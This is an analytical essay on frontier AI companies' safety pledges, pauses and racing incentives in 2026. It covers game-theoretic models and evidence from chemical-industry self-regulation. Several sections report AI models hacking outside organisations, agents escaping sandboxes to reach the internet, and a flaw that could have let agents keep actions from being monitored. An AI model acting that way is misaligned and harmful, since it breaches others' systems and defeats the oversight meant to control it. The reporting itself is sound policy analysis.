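Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance but argues that the company broke promises other people had relied on. He thinks this will make it harder for developers and governments to trust each other. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the rewrite inside Anthropic, replies that the specific commitments were a mistake and that public goals work better. The old policy let the board amend it, so Anthropic probably followed the text. But Mowshowitz's complaint is about what people reasonably took the text to mean, and he is right about that, because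 a pledge is of little use to people planning around it if the company can withdraw it just before it becomes hard to keep.

### What remains of the pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, kept the rival clause. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving models it calls "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and looks likely to speed up further.

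If Anthropic builds such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This duty ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If competitors have such models, or soon will, and all of them have strong safeguards, Anthropic must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. But if a close competitor has weak safeguards, Anthropic has no duty to delay and says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

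The most likely situation is also one in which a careless rival is close. Amodei has written that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The clause may also matter soon for Anthropic. METR found that the company's progress has roughly doubled in speed. That finding covers only well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold, but it is close enough to the threshold that somebody at the company will have to decide whether it has been crossed.

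### OpenAI's exception for a careless rival

OpenAI made a smaller change in 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that its own safeguards would do less to reduce the total danger once such a system was available. Under its own conditions, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

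These conditions make the exception narrower than Anthropic's, because OpenAI would still have to do better than the careless company. But OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them. The exception was in force in June 2026. OpenAI promised in August to rewrite the framework, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported, but the new version hadn't appeared by 9 November, so the exception apparently still stands.

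### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026 four developers had to admit that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the dates. On 21 July OpenAI took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion about a week earlier. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins on 30 July after searching its own records. On 5 August it emerged that Meta's Muse model had hacked another company because of a mistake in the set-up of a cybersecurity test run by an outside firm, Irregular.

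On 18 September, Google admitted that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. The model guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. Google disclosed the hacks only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

Anthropic did best of the companies on this list, because it found the break-ins itself and announced them. But it announced them nine days after OpenAI's announcement, when every developer had reason to expect questions. No company voluntarily disclosed such an incident before Hugging Face caught one.

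### Three retreats by OpenAI

OpenAI first retreated in August, partly to follow its framework's rules on models like Astra and partly in reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed.

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running any job in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then restored a more limited way to run code and checked each job before letting it restart. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the new standards caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, on top of the two-week halt to some reinforcement learning. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying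 that staff would have to wait "as long as it takes" for their training runs to meet the requirements.

The second retreat came in September, when OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company then set teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted research environments, and they found several. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it. The pause therefore began on 20 September, a few days before the press reported the incident.

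OpenAI therefore seems to have paused before outsiders knew about this escape, although it was already under close scrutiny because of events that summer. It attributed the pause to the incident and the need for stronger security, and did not cite a rule in its framework. The pause was still useful. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on.

People outside OpenAI have no way to confirm that the problem is solved. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness affecting its working safeguards,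 but that they hadn't verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

On 28 September, while that pause was still in force, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reported that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. Giving up a planned release is a more obvious commercial sacrifice than delaying research, and OpenAI did so before any customer had been harmed. But a model that ignores the limits of its instructions is also a bad product, and a company selling it to banks and hospitals would have reason to fear lawsuits even without a safety framework.

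### Anthropic and Meta

After break-ins by Claude, Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its internal ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). For several weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning in the training environments it considered riskier. Most of this training had resumed by 1 September.

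The delay clauses in the new Responsible Scaling Policy did not require any of these steps, since they deal with highly capable models and the behaviour of rivals. The company acted after a serious failure, as a responsible company should, though a worried one would have done the same. Stopping the outside evaluations removed the chance of another break-in during a test, but it also meant that fewer outsiders were examining the models before release.

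Meta's case is the hardest to interpret. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Meta may have been following its framework or reacting to the August break-in. Outsiders can't tell which without Meta's test results or the dates of its internal decisions.

### A delay without an incident

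On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. The company had planned to start in November but will now wait until January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. He wrote in an essay that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in Global News, *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*). Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

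Anthropic is using the delay to improve security and alignment. It is moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to this work, and it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If Anthropic leads its American rivals by three months, a six-week delay would use up half that lead.

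Amodei also announced that for 14 days after Anthropic finishes a new advanced model, it won't use that model to help build the next one. But he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry. He says that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait, and that even a short one keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

Rumours had spread the previous weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption, but the company hasn't confirmed them and some experts doubt them. The delay looks better on the second test than anything else a developer did in 2026, but it does badly on the first, since no published rule required it.

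The third test is a matter of judgement. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters that day, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei was also asking Congress for a law along similar lines, and lawmakers would have been less likely to listen if his company had done nothing itself.

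Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day it announced a six-week delay in training its latest model, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A one-day rise can have many causes, and the delay could still hurt the company if a rival uses the time well. But the rise makes it harder to argue that Anthropic's leaders defied their shareholders.

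Amodei claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. He had listed examples earlier in the autumn in a reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including strict filters on biology questions, a delay to the Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a clash with the US defence department.

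Anthropic's clash with the Defense Secretary is the most telling of these cases. The company's usage rules forbid domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal uses. On the same day in February that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it until the end of the week to relax those rules, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The government was pushing Anthropic to abandon a written rule, so government pressure can't explain why the company resisted.

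Calvin's own list included the rewritten policy, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. He also cited a letter to Congress that attributed the break-ins to faulty set-up, not to the models' goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. Mowshowitz, who compares the lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that Amodei's examples were costly, but adds that in several of them other considerations forced the company to act as it did, in ways that weren't obvious to the public.

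### The cases against the three tests

| Case | Did a written rule require it? | Did it come before public exposure? | What else could explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds the first Claude, 2022 | No | Yes | Little; Amodei feared starting a race |
| Anthropic delays Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Largely | Yes | Fear of blame for an attack |
| Anthropic adds stricter weapons safeguards, May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Fear of blame for an attack |
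| OpenAI adds its exception for rivals, 2025 | No; it loosened a rule | Yes | Competition |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February 2026 | No; it removed a rule | Yes | Competition and federal politics |
| Anthropic clashes with the defence department, 2026 | Yes, its usage rules | Yes | Reputation; the government pushed the other way |
| OpenAI pauses Astra work and some training, August 2026 | Partly | No | The Hugging Face break-in |
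| Anthropic pauses tests and riskier training, summer 2026 | No | Unclear; it followed the break-ins | Embarrassment and liability |
| Meta delays Muse, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | The August break-in |
| OpenAI pauses training, September 2026 | None cited | Yes for the new escape, but after the summer's break-ins | Scrutiny since July |
| OpenAI halts GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | None cited | Yes for this model, but after the summer's break-ins | Liability; an unreliable product |
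| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | No | Yes, by its own account | Share sale, protests, a campaign for a new law |

Companies gave something up in ten of these twelve cases, so developers do sometimes put safety ahead of speed. But ten in twelve isn't a success rate, because a company that quietly ignored one of its rules wouldn't appear in the table.

The table gives much less support to the idea that promises caused the restraint. OpenAI made all its 2026 sacrifices after the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic's summer pauses followed its own break-ins. The two 2025 cases best isolate the effect of a safety framework, and they required about a week and what Anthropic called a reasonable expense. Both happened under a version of the policy that Anthropic has since replaced. No rule required the larger sacrifices, in 2022 and November 2026, which suggests that the views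 of the people in charge matter at least as much as the documents they sign.

Anthropic's next decision could provide better evidence. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January, but no one else can check that standard. The company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If Anthropic binds itself to that framework and states in it which results would stop a training run, outsiders could compare its next difficult choice with a rule it wrote beforehand.

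## Why competition weakens a promise

A company that delays a model for safety bears all the losses from the delay, while everyone, including its rivals, benefits from the lower risk. If its rivals don't delay too, the company may lose customers without making the world much safer. Anthropic's leaders cited competition when they dropped the company's pledge to pause. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when competition is a good reason to drop a pledge and what would have to change for a company to keep a promise that puts it at a disadvantage.

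### Two companies and one promise

Suppose two companies have each promised to test any powerful model for several months before releasing it. The table shows how well a company does, counting both its profits and safety.

| | Rival keeps its promise | Rival breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its promise | 3 | 1 |
| Company breaks its promise | 4 | 2 |

Both companies would rather both test (3 each) than both skip the tests (2 each). But each company gains 1 by skipping them, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival tests, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival doesn't. So both break their promise and end up with 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even a company that sincerely wants both to test does better by breaking its own promise.

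A penalty can change the result. Suppose an outsider catches a breach with probability p, and the company then pays a penalty F. The expected penalty is p × F, so the company does better by keeping the promise when p × F is more than 1. If the outsider catches one breach in four, F has to exceed 4, which is more than everything the company earns when it is the only one to break the promise. With better auditors, a smaller penalty would be enough, but if the penalty is zero, even a perfect auditor makes no difference. The White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the Accord set no penalties, so F is whatever embarrassment, lost business or legal trouble follows a breach.

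Companies may not need a penalty if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each keeps its promise until the other breaks it, and never trusts the other again after that. A company that breaks the promise gains 1 now but loses 1 in every later round, because it gets 2 instead of 3. Let d be the present value of a payoff of 1 in the next round. The later losses are then worth d + d² + d³ and so on, or d/(1 − d), which is at least 1 when d is at least 1/2. So if a payoff next round is worth at least half as much as the same payoff now, both companies can keep the promise without a government's help.

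That is a serious argument for self-regulation, but it relies on companies noticing a breach quickly. If a company can hide a breach for an extra round, it gains 1 + d before the rival reacts, and d has to be at least 0.71 for the promise to hold. A developer that uses an unreleased model for its own research might hide its progress for months.

The argument also fails if companies believe that the first to succeed wins everything. A company that sees a 60% chance that this round will settle the race for good can't value the next round (d) at more than 0.4, which is below the threshold. The payoff for breaking the promise also grows. If a company received 20 instead of 4 for being the only one to break it, d would have to be at least 17/18, or about 0.94. The belief has this effect even if it is wrong. Developers that expect their models to start improving themselves soon have the most reason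 to want a safety promise, but they also have the most reason to doubt that a rival will keep one.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out the standard model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team also has a level of enmity e towards the others. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

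When nobody knows how skilled any team is, a team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But with n teams, a team would have won anyway one time in n, and then the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/µ equals 1/n, so each team chooses a safety level of s = µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1. With µ at 1 and full enmity (e = 1), two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. Halving the enmity removes the risk with two teams and reduces it to 60% with five.

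This race is more dangerous when the teams know each other's skill. The leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is very little if the second team is close behind. With two teams and full enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. This is a difficulty for people who want AI companies to be more open with each other, but Armstrong and colleagues describe a single race, in which a team has no later chance to respond to what it learns. In the repeated game above, the companies need that knowledge to hold each other to their promises.

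Racing is also not necessarily the best choice regardless of what the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that people overestimate what the winner gains, and that racing increases the risk of catastrophe for the racer too and makes opponents more likely to race. In the two-company game, suppose the danger of an untested model lowers the lone breaker's payoff from 4 to 2.5. A company that expects its rival to keep the promise now does better by keeping it too, with a payoff of 3. If it expects the rival to break the promise, it still does better by breaking its own. Both companies keeping the promise and both breaking it are now stable outcomes. To keep its promise, each company mainly needs good evidence that the other will do the same.

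*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result using a more detailed model. Two companies can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Once the leading AI model gets ahead of safety research, both companies face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is moderate, racing and restraint are both possible. When it is high, restraint is stable but racing by both companies is not. The companies care only about their own profits, so a dangerous enough technology could make even selfish executives slow down. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide what their internal models can do, because a company that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

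In that model, both companies know how large the risk is, but real executives disagree about it. An executive who thinks the danger is high can see restraint as self-interest, while a rival who thinks it is low sees an ordinary commercial race. A credible public measurement of the danger might therefore encourage cooperation as much as a new promise would.

People in a laboratory version of the race behaved roughly as these models would predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The participants weren't running companies with boards and lawyers, but the result suggests that companies that have fallen behind may be the hardest to bring into an agreement.

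### One careful company or a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses an example with three developers to examine how much one company can achieve by slowing down alone. The example covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When all three developers race, they put half of their computing power into making models more capable, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

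If one company almost stops this research, the other two cut their share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If the same limit binds all three, the period lasts 69 months and the risk falls to 6%. The lone company therefore achieves about a quarter of the reduction that a limit on all three would.

Each company keeps the full benefit of arriving earlier, including a better chance of winning the market, but bears only a third of the extra danger. So in Gan's example, a racing company would accept another month's delay only if the delay reduced the danger 33 times as much as the three companies would require if they decided together. Adding a fourth company makes them race even harder.

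These numbers illustrate an argument and aren't forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore can't show that real companies race this hard. The common rule's limit of 0.06% of computing power is also extreme. The conclusion that a common rule works better than one company holding back alone is less sensitive to these choices. If the starting risk were 25%, a common rule would still lower it to about 4%.

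### The July letter and Amodei's proposal

Many people at the companies say they are in this position. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta and included senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They wanted to be able to slow down if it became necessary, and acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against any company doing so alone.

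OpenAI backed the aim as a company. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, it said that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world needs to pace it, and that it hoped to help with work led by the US government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). None of this committed anyone to slow down or settled when to do so.

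On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that developers must slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities, to give safety work time to keep up. He worried that AI was already speeding up AI research and that a more capable version of the Hugging Face swarm could do far more damage. He thought misaligned agents might, within six to twelve months, build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in harm. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that even an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk.

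He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would host embedded evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He didn't ask companies to stop training models.

The steps address different parts of the two-company game. Evaluators with good access make it harder for a company to hide a breach, which helps most if companies expect to keep dealing with each other. The limits in the second step would apply to several companies at once, so no company would have to accept the payoff of 1 by going first. But someone would still have to set the limits and decide what happens to a company that exceeds them.

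Altman agreed that the industry needs to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", but this fell well short of a full endorsement because he didn't propose any policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose not to release new capabilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding releases would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but companies could still use each new model to build the next one, which is the most worrying part of the race. Outsiders would also know less about the companies' progress.

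Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that an unrestrained race is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes" but objects to letting the industry set its own speed. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on everyone's progress tends to keep the leader in front. Such a limit could still be a good idea, but trailing companies will question why they should accept one written by the leader.

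Amodei also hopes to give companies more to gain from being careful, an approach Anthropic calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the two-company game, if keeping a promise attracted recruits worth more than 1 to a company, it would do better by keeping the promise, even without an auditor or penalty. But job candidates can reward only the practices they can see. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but thinks the larger strategy also speeds up the race it is meant to make more responsible, because Anthropic builds ever stronger models while setting the example.

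### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can also promise to slow down only if its rivals do. This promise is much easier to make, because the company never has to stay careful while a rival races ahead. But two companies can both make it and carry on as before, each waiting for the other, without breaking their word. To slow down together, they would need a common starting date and someone who can confirm that both have started.

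Most of the conditions in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks do the opposite, letting a company do less if a rival is careless. Anthropic's duty to match its competitors when they all have strong safeguards comes closer.

Conditional promises also become more fragile as the group grows. Suppose six companies each promise restraint for as long as the other five keep to it, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all six hold is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. If they agreed to carry on after a single breach, the chance that the agreement survives would rise to about 89%, but five companies would then have to keep their limits while the sixth pulled ahead. A rule that let them respond in proportion, for example by relaxing one limit and keeping the rest, might be easier to accept than one that ends the agreement at the first breach.

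### The antitrust obstacle

Antitrust law may stop AI companies from agreeing to slow down together, even if they all want to. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer customers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of this law could deter companies from testing models jointly or sharing safety information, even when doing so would clearly be beneficial. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argued that antitrust law might prevent it.

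Amodei anticipated this problem, writing that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The government wouldn't have to take part in the companies' talks, but he wanted it to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Such a waiver would let companies compare test results and discuss standards. It might not cover an agreement to train more slowly, which, unlike those conversations, would have a downside for customers.

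Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow their products, so that subscribers will get less for their money, and they want to represent paying users across the country. The complaint treats Amodei's essay and his rivals' approving replies the same day as the main act of coordination, and cites the July letter as a sign that it had begun earlier (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

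The plaintiffs have to show that these public statements amounted to an agreement. That may be difficult, since Musk said publicly that research probably wouldn't slow. But a company's lawyers could advise against the next joint statement even if they expect to win. Employees may also hesitate to sign an open letter asking for government help if it could become evidence against their employer.

The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They say that rivals may not "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", and that companies can act responsibly in a competitive market. Slowing down alone works if customers and staff reward careful companies enough to cover the cost. If they don't, a company that slows down alone loses out to its rivals, while the law forbids the collective restraint that companies might be able to sustain.

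The Accord's signatories promised to meet regularly on safety standards. As the repeated game suggests, these meetings could help, because a shared standard makes a breach easier to recognise and companies that expect to meet again have more to lose from one. Standards for safety controls are also easier to defend in court than a limit on output. Gan cites official guidance that certain joint work on standards gets a "rule of reason" review, which weighs its benefits against its harm to competition. But the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that the meetings may still raise antitrust concerns.

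The meetings won't slow the race if they deal only with controls. If audits in Gan's example led every company to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the companies would feel safer and race harder. They would raise the share for research from 50% to 75% by taking computing power away from customers. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. With the same share for safety and a common limit on research, it would fall to about 4%.

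### The case against slowing down

Amodei gives one of the best reasons not to slow down. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the cures, each year of delay means that many people die who could have been saved. Advocates of pacing have to show that the extra time would reduce the risk of disaster enough to justify those deaths. That depends on how well developers use the time, and a year's delay would not be justified if safety researchers made little progress during it.

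Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that a slowdown, like strict rules, could protect large companies. A limit on training runs, for example, would leave today's leaders with products that newcomers couldn't overtake. A government could reduce this problem by applying the limit only to the most capable models, but the leaders would have reason to lobby for a broader limit.

Competition from China is the most common objection. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". An agreement among American companies would not bind their Chinese rivals. Pacing is milder than a pause, but Amodei wants an extra year or two, and Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would need only about six months to catch up. Alberto, however, thinks China is too far behind for this to matter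 much.

Amodei shares the concern and says a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He wants tighter limits on chip exports and better protection against the theft and copying of models. These measures could give American companies more time to be careful, but they also make an agreement with China harder to reach. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. To Beijing, the offer looks like a request to accept second place, so any joint slowdown would need terms closer to those of a US-China deal like Plan A.

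*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing China would leave less time for alignment work, make it harder to cooperate with China on safety research, and encourage secrecy that prevents public debate. Officials might tolerate a greater than 10% chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Anyone who cites China as a reason not to slow down therefore needs to say how large a chance of losing control they would accept to stay ahead, and how much of the lead they would give up to reduce it.

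## Whether self-regulation worked in other industries

Game theory can show when a company gains by breaking a promise, but not how often companies do so. The best evidence of how often they do comes from American chemical manufacturers. Some joined a self-regulation scheme and others didn't, but federal law required both groups to report their pollution, so researchers could estimate what members would have done without the scheme. Nobody has managed to make a similar estimate for AI developers.

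### Promises without penalties in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices, and required all its members to adopt it.

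*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that the programme set no targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, but it decided by how much, and in principle it could comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress in a yearly report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the rules, but had never done so.

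King and Lenox used the government's Toxics Release Inventory to follow 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Dirtier firms were more likely to join. Neither of the study's two statistical models showed any benefit from membership. In one, members improved more slowly than non-members. In the other, which compared each firm with itself over time, membership made no significant difference, but this is a weak test because it relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

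Meanwhile, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. A member could truthfully have claimed a large reduction since joining, and only a comparison with non-members would have shown that the programme probably didn't cause it. The same problem affects every AI scorecard that counts what companies did after they signed a commitment.

Members might also have been companies whose plants were unusually hard to clean up, which would make a simple comparison unfair to the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this using 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. Their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical facing local pressure to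 clean up a plant in New Jersey. That would make it cheaper for Dow to join, and its Louisiana plant would then become a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana.

By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase cancelled more than three years of progress. If Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana too, the estimate would be biased, but in a way that made membership look better than it was. The size of the increase is less certain, because in the working paper, which used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, it was 7% to 9% and appeared only in some versions of the calculation.

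King and Lenox suggest that joining might lead a company to pollute more because membership made companies look alike from the outside. A heavy polluter could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and face less pressure to improve. A careless AI developer could benefit in the same way from publishing a safety framework.

### Why accidents fell when pollution didn't

Responsible Care also covered plant safety, and seems to have improved it. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same years. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. To correct for firms choosing whether to join, they used the share of a firm's toxic emissions that federal rules would force it to cut anyway. A firm with a high share gave up less by joining,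 and emissions rules shouldn't directly affect accidents.

Membership prevented an estimated 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching member plants with similar non-member plants instead gave an estimate of only 0.66.

The larger estimate is hard to believe. The researchers' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that member plants had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. The 69% reduction depends on the model's estimate that members would otherwise have had 4.31, nearly four times the non-members' rate. The model also gives a rate of 6.70 without the programme for accidents linked to chemical processes or to the programme's own codes. These accidents are included in the total, so their rate can't be higher than the total rate. The model is plainly imprecise, and its main result is significant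 only at the 10% level. The matching estimate is more plausible, though matching can't correct for dangers that the researchers had no data on. Even 0.66 fewer accidents would save about $180 million a year.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the different results for pollution and accidents to the companies' incentives. A plant with fewer accidents pays less for insurance and lawsuits, and its workers also want to prevent accidents because their lives are at risk. Managers can prevent many accidents just by paying attention to safety, which the programme encouraged by making chief executives sign reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution usually requires expensive new equipment, and companies often gained nothing from it because the law did not restrict several of the pollutants.

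If the same is true of AI, promises should work best where a failure would hurt the developer, such as the theft of a model that was expensive to train, and worst where a company has to give up sales to reduce a risk that falls mostly on other people.

### What certification added

When the research first drew attention, the industry replied that it had already replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a modern management system, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member of the programme needed certification from an independent auditor. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox had directly helped the programme "achieve its promise".

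Later results don't bear this out. In a preliminary draft, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) compared members and non-members before and after the change, using data from 1995 to 2010. They found that certification had no significant effect on members' emissions. Another study, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, covered 1,460 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

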